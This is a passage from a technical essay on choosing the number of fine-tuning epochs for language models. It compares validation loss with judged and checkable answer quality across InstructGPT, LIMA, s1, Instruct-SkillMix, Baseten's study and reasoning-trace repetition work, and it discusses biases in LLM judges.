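The InstructGPT paper cites Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, as a precedent for the early rise in validation loss. That project taught GPT-3 models to summarise novels by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. Its behaviour-cloning models trained for one epoch, with settings from OpenAI's earlier work on summarisation. The 2021 paper doesn't compare different numbers of epochs or show a rising validation curve. Several people worked on both projects, so the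 citation may refer to something they saw but did not publish. The published evidence shows only that much the same group had earlier stopped after one epoch.

The book project offers some indirect support for the sharpening explanation. Wu and colleagues had the cloned models summarise single passages at several temperatures, and labellers rated the summaries. The 6-billion-parameter model did best at about 0.6 and the 175-billion-parameter model at about 0.3. These one-epoch models therefore benefited from sharpening at sampling time, as the early checkpoint did in the worked example. But temperature made little difference when the larger model summarised whole books.

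The 16-epoch models served as the SFT baselines in the paper's comparisons. The final InstructGPT models came from reinforcement learning that started from separate models, which Ouyang and colleagues trained for only two epochs on the demonstrations, mixed with 10% pretraining text. They chose the learning rate by looking for low validation loss on both kinds of text. They also tried a single epoch, and the results after reinforcement learning did not seem sensitive to the choice. The paper does not explain why the number of epochs differs so much between the two groups. Reinforcement learning depends on the model producing varied answers, and 16 epochs might have left too little variety, but this is a guess.

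### LIMA's two curves

LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for 15 epochs. With a batch size of 32, each epoch took about 31 updates and the full run about 470. The learning rate fell linearly from 0.00001 to 0.000001. Like InstructGPT, LIMA used residual dropout, with a rate that rose from zero at the bottom layer to 0.3 at the top.

The appendix figure plots two curves from step 60 to step 420, roughly from the end of the second epoch to the middle of the fourteenth. The first curve shows perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers, which rises on an axis marked from 6 to 10. (Going from 6 to 10 would add 0.51 nats per token to the loss.) The second shows the average helpfulness of the model's own answers, which rises from roughly 3.9 to 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 6. The team reports similar trends for models with 7 billion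 and 30 billion parameters and for other mixtures of training data.

GPT-3.5 gave the helpfulness scores on this curve, and no human rated those answers. The paper reports agreement with people only for GPT-4, which compared pairs of answers instead of grading them one at a time. The team picked LIMA's checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. Crowd workers then compared the finished model with five other assistants on 300 prompts. They preferred it to a version of the same base model that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples.

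The human comparison shows that a model can write good answers well after its perplexity has started to rise. But the crowd workers never saw answers from an earlier checkpoint with lower perplexity, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the later model was better.

The forum post *MetaAI* criticises the LIMA paper for including no benchmark tests and for counting ties in LIMA's favour in its headline figures. The post estimates that, with ties removed, LIMA would win 64% of comparisons with Alpaca and 29% of those with GPT-4. The missing benchmarks matter more for deciding when to stop training, because testing each checkpoint on factual or mathematical questions would have shown whether later answers were more often correct or only better presented. One reply argues that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks. That may be right for ranking finished assistants,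 but LIMA's curve of generation quality during training was not based on human evaluation.

The rise of about 0.3 points over LIMA's later epochs is fairly large, if it is real. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the score of 7-billion-parameter models by 0.5 points on the same six-point scale. The two figures come from models of different sizes, however.

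### Other explanations for the LIMA result

The figure has no error bars, but random variation between prompts probably does not explain the whole rise. If the team scored answers to its 300 test prompts, as it did in the data-quality experiments, and scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, each average would have a standard error of about 0.06. The difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about 0.08, and a rise of 0.3 is nearly four times that. Differences between neighbouring checkpoints are much smaller and could easily be noise.

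The figure follows checkpoints within one long run, so the learning rate changed along with the number of epochs, as in InstructGPT. It fell from about 0.0000088 at step 60 to about 0.0000019 at step 420, and part of the later checkpoints' advantage could come from the lower rate.

Extra epochs also mean extra updates to the model. At step 60, LIMA had had far fewer updates than InstructGPT's smaller models, which received about 400 in their first epoch. Some of LIMA's improvement may therefore have come from training for longer, and fresh examples might have worked as well as repeated ones. More updates do not help indefinitely, though. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples with the same settings, which also multiplied the number of updates, but the GPT-3.5 score levelled off.

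The grading rubric is a more serious problem. Under the instructions to GPT-3.5, a very helpful answer that lacks a clear structure gets a 5. To get a 6, an answer must also be easy to follow by "explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". A checkpoint's score could therefore rise just because the layout of its answers changed.

LIMA could well have learned to do that from its training data. The 1,000 examples included 200 articles from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides. These articles are long and, based on the average lengths in the paper, made up just over half of the answer tokens. Stack Exchange answers made up about 31%. If the model gradually came to write more like wikiHow, its answers would gain headings and numbered steps, which the rubric rewards. The model would also assign less probability to the wording of Stack Exchange answers, so perplexity would rise.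 Both curves could then result from a change of format, with no improvement in the content.

One of the team's experiments counts against this explanation. With the same judge and rubric, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on wikiHow scored lower than one trained only on filtered Stack Exchange answers, so the wikiHow style alone evidently does not produce the best scores. But the wikiHow model was trained only on "how to" questions, which may have hurt its answers to other requests. Grading LIMA's answers again with the formatting removed would be a more direct test.

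The two curves also come from different prompts. The 50 prompts for choosing checkpoints and the 300 test prompts had no reference answers, so the team could not compute perplexity on them and used Stack Exchange instead. The team had written 200 of LIMA's training answers itself, in a uniform tone that it thought suited an assistant. Stack Exchange answers come from many people with different writing styles. A model that adopts the assistant's tone more consistently will tend to get worse at predicting those answers, even if it is doing what the team wanted. Perplexity on held-out answers in the assistant's own style might have risen later, or by less.

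A validation set from one source also cannot detect improvements in kinds of answers it does not contain. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn dialogues to the 1,000 examples, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures dropped from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In another experiment, adding six examples with unusual formatting requirements greatly improved the model's answers to a few similar requests. Six examples can affect at most six of the 31 updates in an epoch, so such a small group may need several passes to have much effect. A loss computed on single Stack Exchange answers would not register this benefit of repetition, which is only a possibility because the team did not vary the number of epochs in these experiments.

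LIMA is not entirely consistent about how perplexity relates to generation quality. Its main text reports no correlation. The appendix reports a negative correlation, which would mean that quality falls as perplexity rises, but the figure shows the two rising together. Going by the figure, the best checkpoints would be those with the highest perplexity, near the end of the 15-epoch run, but the team chose checkpoints from epochs 5 to 10. The paper doesn't give a reason. Perhaps the people who read the answers saw no further improvement after that, or saw a decline that GPT-3.5 missed. Fifty prompts are also too few to distinguish reliably between neighbouring checkpoints.

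### A contrary report about GPT-J

One practitioner who had done a lot of fine-tuning with GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, came to the opposite conclusion, writing on a discussion forum that training for more than one epoch was always harmful. Extra epochs had seemed to help on one dataset, but the practitioner then examined the validation loss token by token and found that some text was accidentally in both the training and validation sets. The extra epochs helped only on that duplicated text and did harm everywhere else.

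A small overlap between the training and validation sets can hide overfitting. Suppose that 10% of validation tokens also occur in the training set, and that after one epoch the loss is 1.50 on both these tokens and the rest. After three more epochs, the loss on the duplicated tokens has fallen to 0.30, while the loss on the others has risen to 1.60. The average is now 1.47, so the model appears to have improved even though it has become worse at predicting nine tenths of the validation set.

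The practitioner's report is compatible with the InstructGPT result. The practitioner and Ouyang and colleagues both found that validation loss got worse after one epoch, but the practitioner did not rate the model's answers. The two accounts differ over whether a rise in loss counts as harm. The practitioner was surprised that OpenAI's fine-tuning service ran for four epochs by default, and wondered whether the company had in mind unusual data, such as foreign or formal languages, that takes longer to learn. OpenAI may instead have chosen the default by looking at answers.

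Overlap can distort measures of generation quality too, because a model that has memorised the answer to a test prompt will do well on that prompt. Splitting the data by customer largely protected InstructGPT from this. LIMA had less protection, because one group of authors wrote 200 of the 1,000 training prompts, another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the paper acknowledges significant contact between the groups. On 20 test prompts with no training example in a related format, LIMA answered 45% excellently and failed on 20%. On a random sample of 50 test prompts, most of which did have a related example, the figures were 50% and 12%. With so few prompts, these differences could be due to chance, so the check gives no sign that LIMA depended on familiar formats. But it covered only the finished model, so it could not show whether scores rose during training because test prompts resembled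 the training data.

### From LIMA to s1

Researchers later used small datasets and repeated epochs to train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. They cite LIMA as a precedent for choosing a small dataset carefully. They trained for 5 epochs in batches of 16, or 315 updates, with a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero.

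| Model | Demonstrations | Epochs | Basis for the number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, SFT baselines | About 13,000 | 16 | Geometric search, with final selection by reward-model score |
| InstructGPT, starting models for reinforcement learning | About 13,000, mixed with pretraining text | 2 | One and two epochs tried, with little difference in the results |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 15, with checkpoints from epochs 5 to 10 | Described as standard; checkpoints chosen by hand |
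| s1 | 1,000 | 5 | No reason given |

Later teams gave less justification for their choice of epoch count. OpenAI's team searched over the number of epochs, at least for its SFT baselines. Zhou and colleagues list 15 epochs among "standard" settings, and Muennighoff and colleagues list 5 among "basic" ones. By 2025, a team could train for five epochs on 1,000 examples without having to defend the choice. This shows that the practice was widely accepted, but not that five epochs are better than two or ten.

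The finished s1 model solved 50.0% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 26.7% for the model it started from, and 92.6% of a broader set of 500 competition problems, up from 84.0%. These figures exclude a further technique that makes the model think for longer. The team used greedy decoding, so sharpening alone cannot explain the gain. The scores compare the model before and after training, so they don't show how much each epoch contributed.

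Training data that contains wrong solutions gives developers another reason to distrust validation loss. Muennighoff and colleagues kept incorrect solutions in the training set because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning, and an automated grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. A random validation sample of this data would contain nearly as many wrong solutions as right ones. The loss would then penalise a model for giving low probability to a wrong final answer, and this alone could raise the loss of a model that had become better at mathematics.

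The team closely examined only one training setting, the maximum length of an example. A limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 74% of the examples, and the resulting model solved 30% of the 2024 competition problems. A model trained with a limit long enough to keep every example whole solved 50%. The difference is only six of 30 problems, but it suggests that routine settings can matter a great deal.

Testing the number of epochs in the same way would have taken little compute. A full run took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours, so five full runs of similar length would have taken about 35 GPU-hours. The team could have scored them on the 90 problems from earlier years of the same competition that it had set aside for development. Every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it without a human or an LLM judge.

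## Epoch sweeps scored by judges of written answers

By 2023, some teams assumed that models needed long training, and their experiments could not have shown otherwise. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, trained each model for at least 15 epochs and picked the best checkpoint only from those saved after epoch 5. They also scored models without judging generated text. On open-ended questions, a model earned a point if it gave the reference answer lower perplexity than every corrupted copy, such as one that credits Justin Bieber with Billie Holiday's jazz. Like the multiple-choice scores discussed earlier, this score can improve while validation loss rises.

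Two later studies scored models' written answers at several epochs. *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) followed one training run on general chat requests. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared separate runs on four business tasks. In both, validation loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch, and judged scores did not fall afterwards. The gain from further training was large in the first study and small or absent in the second.

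### Instruct-SkillMix: fifteen scored checkpoints

Instruct-SkillMix generates demonstrations automatically. GPT-4 Turbo lists the skills needed to answer requests, then writes a request and an answer that use a random pair of those skills. To compare checkpoints, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on 4,000 such examples for 15 epochs. After each epoch, the model answered 100 held-out prompts, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared its answers with the reference answers. The team also scored every checkpoint on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with its own.

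| Epoch | Validation loss | Held-out win rate, length-controlled | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | AlpacaEval win rate, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 27.8% | 22.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5% | 29.7% | 34.4% |
| 9 | 1.97 | 45.6% | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% | 35.1% |
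| 13 | 2.24 | 45.6% | 29.4% | 34.0% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% | 35.1% |

The classical rule would keep epoch 2, which had a length-controlled win rate of 16.5% on AlpacaEval. Kaur and colleagues kept epoch 11, which had the highest length-controlled win rate on the held-out prompts and scored 29.77% on AlpacaEval. With 805 prompts, the standard error of each AlpacaEval figure is at most about 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain the 13-point gap. By epoch 15, perplexity had almost tripled, from 3.3 to 9.4.

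The rise in loss poorly predicts how much the answers changed. Between epochs 2 and 5, the win rate rose by 11.7 points while the loss rose by only 0.12 nats. Between epochs 7 and 15, the loss rose by another 0.63 nats while the win rate rose by about one point.

The choice of epoch 11 was partly luck. With 100 prompts, the standard error is close to 5 points, and the held-out win rates at epochs 10 and 12 were 39.5% and 42.8%, far below epoch 11's 52.8%. The last checkpoint scored 30.8% on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the selected one. The evidence against stopping at the loss minimum is therefore much stronger than the evidence for choosing one late checkpoint over another. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, likewise found that selecting checkpoints by their generated answers beat selecting by loss, but could not show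 that it beat keeping the final checkpoint.

### Length control

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how strongly a judge's preference for longer answers can affect win rates. One GPT-4 model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a regression that predicts the probability that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer to prompt $x$:

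$$P = \sigma\left(a_m + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + c_m\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term $a_m$ is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_m$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt and $c_m$ is how strongly difficulty affects this model's chances. After fitting the regression, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

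With this correction, the concise version of the GPT-4 model scored 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

On the held-out prompts of Instruct-SkillMix, controlling for length lowered epoch 11's win rate from 82.3% to 52.8%. On AlpacaEval, however, the raw and length-controlled win rates both rose by about 80% between epochs 2 and 11, so longer answers don't explain most of the improvement there. The correction removes only the effect of length, so a preference for headings or bullet points would still affect the scores.

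### Learning rate and number of updates

All 15 checkpoints come from a single run whose learning rate followed a cosine schedule down to zero after a short warm-up. Later checkpoints therefore had the advantage of a lower learning rate, as with LIMA's curve. But this does not seem to have been the main cause of the improvement, because about four fifths of the gain between epochs 2 and 15 had occurred by epoch 5, when the learning rate was still about 78% of its peak.

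A more likely explanation is that two epochs were too little training. With batches of 64, the epoch-2 checkpoint had received only 125 updates, at a peak learning rate of 0.000002. Kaur and colleagues also trained Mistral on 1,000 examples of the same kind for up to 15 epochs, or about 235 updates, and the checkpoint they selected from that run scored 27.5% on AlpacaEval. In the 4,000-example run, the checkpoint after four epochs, or 250 updates, scored 26.2%. The scores were close at a similar number of updates, despite the difference in repetition, which suggests that the benefit came from more training rather than from repetition itself. The comparison is rough because the two checkpoints came at different points in their learning-rate schedules.

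### Separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs

O'Neill and colleagues removed the learning-rate confound by training a separate model for each number of epochs, each with a complete warm-up and decay. They trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using both full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The data consisted of 5,000 examples from each of four customers of Baseten, where the three authors work. Each dataset had its own evaluation, and GPT-5.5 did the grading.

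| Dataset | Average demonstration, in Qwen3 tokens | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 167 | Share of answers that follow the instructions |
| Leasing | 219 | Share of answers without a critical error |
| Security | 998 | Agreement between the answer's findings and the reference findings |
| Docs | 3,019 | Grade for markup and writing |

For every combination of model, dataset and training method, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose through epoch eight. On the harder tasks, it ended 40% to 120% above the minimum. Mistral's loss rose by 90%. In further runs, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B overfitted even more by this measure.

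The judged score did not fall as the loss rose, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the score improved. The section on epochs reports that the score "holds or rises" through eight epochs and that the judge rated the eight-epoch models as good or better, while the introduction and conclusion state that judged quality does not improve. Both descriptions could fit a score that rose for some combinations and stayed flat for most. The result is good evidence that rising loss need not mean worse answers, but weak evidence that training past two epochs makes answers better.

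If the judge's score only holds steady after the loss minimum, a developer who stops there loses nothing on the task. If the score rises, the developer has to weigh the gain against side effects. Small gains would be hard to detect because the judge graded 200 answers per dataset in the paper's main evaluations, which gives a pass rate near 70% a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

Several differences could explain why extra epochs helped Mistral so much more. Its epoch-2 checkpoint had not been through the learning-rate decay and had received much less training. O'Neill and colleagues used a learning rate of about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, 15 times Mistral's. With batches of 16, which they found best for docs, two epochs of their data take 625 updates, five times as many as Mistral had received. Their tasks were also narrower than general chat, so there may have been less left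 to learn after two epochs. The loss minimum can come before a model has finished learning to answer, or at about the same time, depending on the training settings.

### Why loss ranks learning rates but not epochs

Another experiment in the same paper seems to contradict the epoch results. O'Neill and colleagues trained 224 models for one epoch each, with various learning rates and batch sizes, and measured the Spearman correlation between validation loss and judged quality. This correlation compares two rankings and equals −1 if the model with the lower loss always has the higher score. Within a given model and training method, it ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. They conclude that choosing by loss is sound within a fixed recipe, but warn against using loss alone to choose the number of epochs.

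The two findings are compatible because loss can be high for different reasons. In the one-epoch experiment, a model with a high loss had usually learned too little, because its learning rate was too low or it received too few updates. A learning rate that was too high could also make training unstable. The team excluded four of the docs models because so many of their answers never ended. Learning too little and unstable training both make a model worse at predicting demonstrations and at writing answers.

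These models had seen each example at most once. Repeated epochs add the sharpening described earlier, which can raise the loss even when the answers the model generates are just as good. The one-epoch models probably differed mainly in refinement, while repeated epochs mainly worsened calibration.

O'Neill and colleagues did not test this explanation. Future work could test it by fitting a separate temperature to each model on held-out data and recomputing the losses. If overconfidence caused most of the rise, the eight-epoch models' losses should fall close to those of the two-epoch models. If their losses stayed high, the eight-epoch models would have become worse at distinguishing likely continuations from unlikely ones, and the steady judged scores would be harder to explain.

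A developer can therefore use validation loss to choose a learning rate or batch size for a one-epoch run, but the same correlation doesn't justify using it to choose the number of epochs. Even in the one-epoch experiment, the correlation was sometimes weak. It was slightly positive, at 0.13, for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on leasing and support, where the models' losses were all close together.

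### The cost in general instruction-following

O'Neill and colleagues also tested their models on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. Under strict scoring, an answer counts as correct only if it follows every instruction in the prompt. The models were not trained for this test, so it shows whether they could still follow instructions outside their customer's task.

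The 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on the support data, Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations, most steeply on tasks with many instructions. They stayed flat on tasks that mainly involve extracting information. LoRA did not prevent the decline. The paper attributes most of the damage to fine-tuning itself rather than to the extra epochs. In the support example, however, Qwen3-8B lost 0.05 over the first two epochs and another 0.39 over the next six.

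O'Neill and colleagues recommend stopping at about two epochs mainly because of this decline, rather than the rise in validation loss. Their recommendation happens to match the classical rule, but it depends on how the developer will use the model. Losing general instruction-following ability matters if the task's instructions may change after deployment, but it may matter little to a customer who will always send the same kind of request.

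Part of the damage may come from the learning rate. The team chose its learning rates in one-epoch runs and kept them for the longer ones, where a lower rate might have been better. In one extra run, they trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs without decaying the learning rate. Its validation loss was 0.13, close to the normal eight-epoch model's 0.14, but it scored only 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the normal model. Its judged score on the task was also lower. If this result holds more generally, finishing the learning-rate decay can improve a model's behaviour without improving its validation loss.

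### Fresh examples instead of extra passes

Where a customer had more data, O'Neill and colleagues compared repeating examples with adding new ones. They used LoRA to train the two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 and 15,000 examples from three of the datasets, for one, two or four epochs. For the same total number of examples processed, using 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Even with the larger datasets, four epochs gave a higher validation loss than the better of the one- and two-epoch runs in every case.

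This comparison relies on the same measure that failed to track judged quality across epochs. Repeating examples could raise the loss just by making a model overconfident, so the 16% difference doesn't prove that fresh examples produce better answers. The team also judged answers from these models, but only 50 per model, and the scores were noisy, with some peaking at four epochs. The IFEval results support fewer passes more firmly, although they also came from only 50 prompts per model. Scores fell from one epoch to four in 10 of 12 cases, by an average of 0.15.

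### Bias in the judges

Neither study had people rate the checkpoints, so the results depend on how well LLM judges can compare them. If a judge favours a feature that is equally common in every checkpoint's answers, the bias largely cancels out. But if the feature becomes more common as training continues, the bias could skew the comparison towards later checkpoints.

Formatting is an obvious candidate. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the judges chose the formatted answer more often than the plain one, by 40 to 76 percentage points. For the fifth, GPT-4o, the difference was 10 points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human raters preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four biased judges.

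A bias of this size could produce a gain like the one in Instruct-SkillMix even if the content of the answers did not improve. If the competing answers always have headings and lists, and the judge picks a formatted answer over an equally good plain one 85% of the time, an early checkpoint that formats 40% of its answers would win 29% of comparisons. A later one that formats 80% would win 43%. Nobody has reported how formatting changed across the Instruct-SkillMix checkpoints, so this explanation remains possible. Counting headings and lists at each epoch would help test it.

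Longer training may also make a model's answers resemble those of the model that wrote its demonstrations, which is a problem if that model or a close relative is the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, then had both of those models judge the results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, each judge's win rate for its own student was, on average, 18.4% above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student. If that mean were 50%, the related judge would give the student 59% and the other judge 41%. The effect almost disappeared when the pair was GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it depends heavily on the models involved. Li and colleagues did not measure how it changes with the number of epochs.

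In Instruct-SkillMix, one version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the demonstrations and another judged the answers. To check for favouritism, Kaur and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus regrade some of their finished models. Claude gave them even higher win rates, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their high scores overall. But the two judges disagreed about small differences between models. Among Mistral models trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, GPT-4 Turbo ranked the 2,000-example model first by length-controlled win rate and Claude ranked it last. Kaur and colleagues also did not have Claude regrade the epoch-2 checkpoint, so the check could not confirm the improvement across epochs.

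Higher judged scores can reflect better presentation rather than greater knowledge or skill. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ten high-scoring answers raised its average score from a GPT judge from 8.06 to about 8.85. Ten examples can teach a model little beyond how to present an answer. The Mistral model trained on 4,000 Instruct-SkillMix examples did no better than the original Mistral on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and slightly worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Kaur and colleagues set out to teach presentation, so they did not fail by their own standard, and users value well-organised answers. They also acknowledge that a model with a high win rate can still give unsuitable answers too often for real use.

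Style is less of a concern for some of O'Neill and colleagues' tasks, since the leasing score depends on critical errors and the security score on specific findings. However, they used the same evaluation to create the training demonstrations and to score the fine-tuned models. For each demonstration, a model wrote a draft, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. A model that imitates these demonstrations more and more closely is likely to keep passing, even if its answers get worse in ways the evaluation doesn't measure.

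This limits what we can conclude from the steady judged scores, but it doesn't account for their disagreement with validation loss. The held-out demonstrations had passed the same evaluation, so both measures reflected the customer's standard. Yet the models became much worse at predicting those demonstrations while their own answers still met that standard. Extra epochs could have a different effect with ordinary data, where many demonstrations contain mistakes or follow inconsistent standards.

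Baseten also has a commercial interest in fine-tuning because it sells model serving, and customers who fine-tune open models need somewhere to run them. This is a reason for caution about the paper's large reported gains from fine-tuning, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.66 on three of the four tasks. It is less of a reason to doubt the epoch results, which include the unflattering finding that training on one customer's task lowered scores on each of the other three. The datasets belong to anonymous customers, which is a bigger obstacle to checking the work because other researchers would have to repeat the experiment on different data.

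## Epoch sweeps scored by checkable answers

Formatting such as headings and lists doesn't affect the score when a program compares an answer with a known solution. In several studies, models still improved on questions with one right answer after the loss minimum, so the improvement wasn't limited to qualities that please LLM judges. However, a model that never reaches an answer gets no credit for good reasoning, so a rising correctness score may mean only that the model has learned to finish its responses.

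### Search agents on HotpotQA

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer them using a search engine, with at most four searches per question. A much larger Qwen model wrote the demonstrations, up to four for each of 1,000 training questions. The researchers trained on one, two, three or all four demonstrations per question, in separate runs of three, five and seven epochs, each with its own learning-rate decay. After every epoch, the model answered 3,000 development questions once each. The table gives the percentage it got right, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.8 points.

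| Demonstrations per question | Epochs in run | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 44.5 | 49.0 | 49.7 | | | | |
| 1 | 5 | 44.9 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 51.5 | 51.5 | | |
| 1 | 7 | 45.4 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 51.7 | | | | |
| 2 | 5 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 | | |
| 2 | 7 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
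| 3 | 3 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 51.8 | | | | |
| 3 | 5 | 48.5 | 51.6 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 52.4 | | |
| 3 | 7 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 50.7 | 52.4 | 52.3 | | | | |
| 4 | 5 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 52.3 | | |
| 4 | 7 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 53.9 |

The researchers computed validation loss on the teacher's demonstrations for 818 other questions, and logged it for 11 of the 12 runs. In 10 of the 11, the first-epoch checkpoint had the lowest loss. In all 11, accuracy was highest at epoch 3 or later. Choosing by loss would have cost between 2.1 and 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9. (The run without a loss curve must be the three-epoch one with four demonstrations, where accuracy peaked at epoch 2 by a tenth of a point.)

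The confidence intervals support training past the first epoch, but not choosing one late epoch over another. In the seven-epoch run on one demonstration per question, the interval is 43.6–47.2% at epoch 1 and 50.3–53.9% at epoch 6, while the intervals from epoch 3 onwards all overlap. Across the 12 runs, the last checkpoint scored on average only 0.3 points below the best one, and luck inflates the best score. Chang and colleagues also had difficulty showing that choosing a checkpoint beats keeping the final one.

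Learning-rate decay explains little of the gain. In the seven-epoch runs, accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 points, 3.7 of them by epoch 3, when the learning rate was still about two thirds of its peak.

The loss curves jump upward at each epoch boundary, where the model starts another pass over the same examples. The lowest loss nearly always came at the end of the first epoch, whether an epoch took 46 updates, with one demonstration per question, or roughly four times as many, with four. The timing of the minimum therefore seems to depend on when repetition starts rather than on how much the model has learned. Accuracy tracked the number of updates more closely. Four epochs on one demonstration per question gave about 51%, and one epoch on four demonstrations per question, with a similar number of updates, gave about 50%.

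The model answered at temperature 1, so sharpening could explain some or all of this improvement. The researchers did not repeat the sweep at a lower temperature.

They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. They tested 16 checkpoints from each of 15 eight-epoch runs, and the most successful checkpoint in every run came between epochs 5 and 8. Because these runs were all the same length, more of the later checkpoints' advantage may come from the decaying learning rate.

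### Repeating a few reasoning traces

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of updates fixed and varied how often the examples repeated. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a reasoning model's written working.) They fine-tuned three models that had only been pretrained (Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B) on 200 to 51,200 reasoning traces for 1 to 256 epochs. No run exceeded 51,200 updates. Each update used one example, so 16 epochs on 3,200 traces took as many updates as one epoch on 51,200. They trained each combination in a separate run with a complete learning-rate schedule.

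The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, with 30 problems each, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For Olmo3-7B, replacing one epoch on 51,200 traces with 16 epochs on 3,200 raised accuracy from 17.7% to 42.3% on AIME 2024, from 22.3% to 39.2% on AIME 2025, and from 11.5% to 34.0% on GPQA. The same change raised the Qwen models' scores by 13 to 29 points. The comparison should, if anything, favour the single epoch, because the team tuned each model's learning rate for one epoch on all 51,200 traces.

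For Olmo3-7B, the team also measured loss on 1,000 held-out traces. As the number of epochs increased, training loss approached zero and validation loss rose substantially, while accuracy on the three tests improved. The model's entropy on the held-out traces fell, as sharpening predicts. The paper plots these results without giving the loss values, so the size of the rise is hard to compare with other studies. At a fixed number of updates, more epochs also mean fewer distinct examples, and the smaller dataset could by itself raise held-out loss.

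Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar advantage for repetition when training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical traces with verified answers. Over 640 updates, eight epochs on about 2,500 traces gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one epoch on about 20,000. Eight epochs on all 20,000, with batches eight times as large, gave 66.0%. Repeating the smaller set beat a single pass over the larger one with the same compute, but more data still helped when there was enough compute to repeat it.

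### Accuracy on training tokens as a stopping signal

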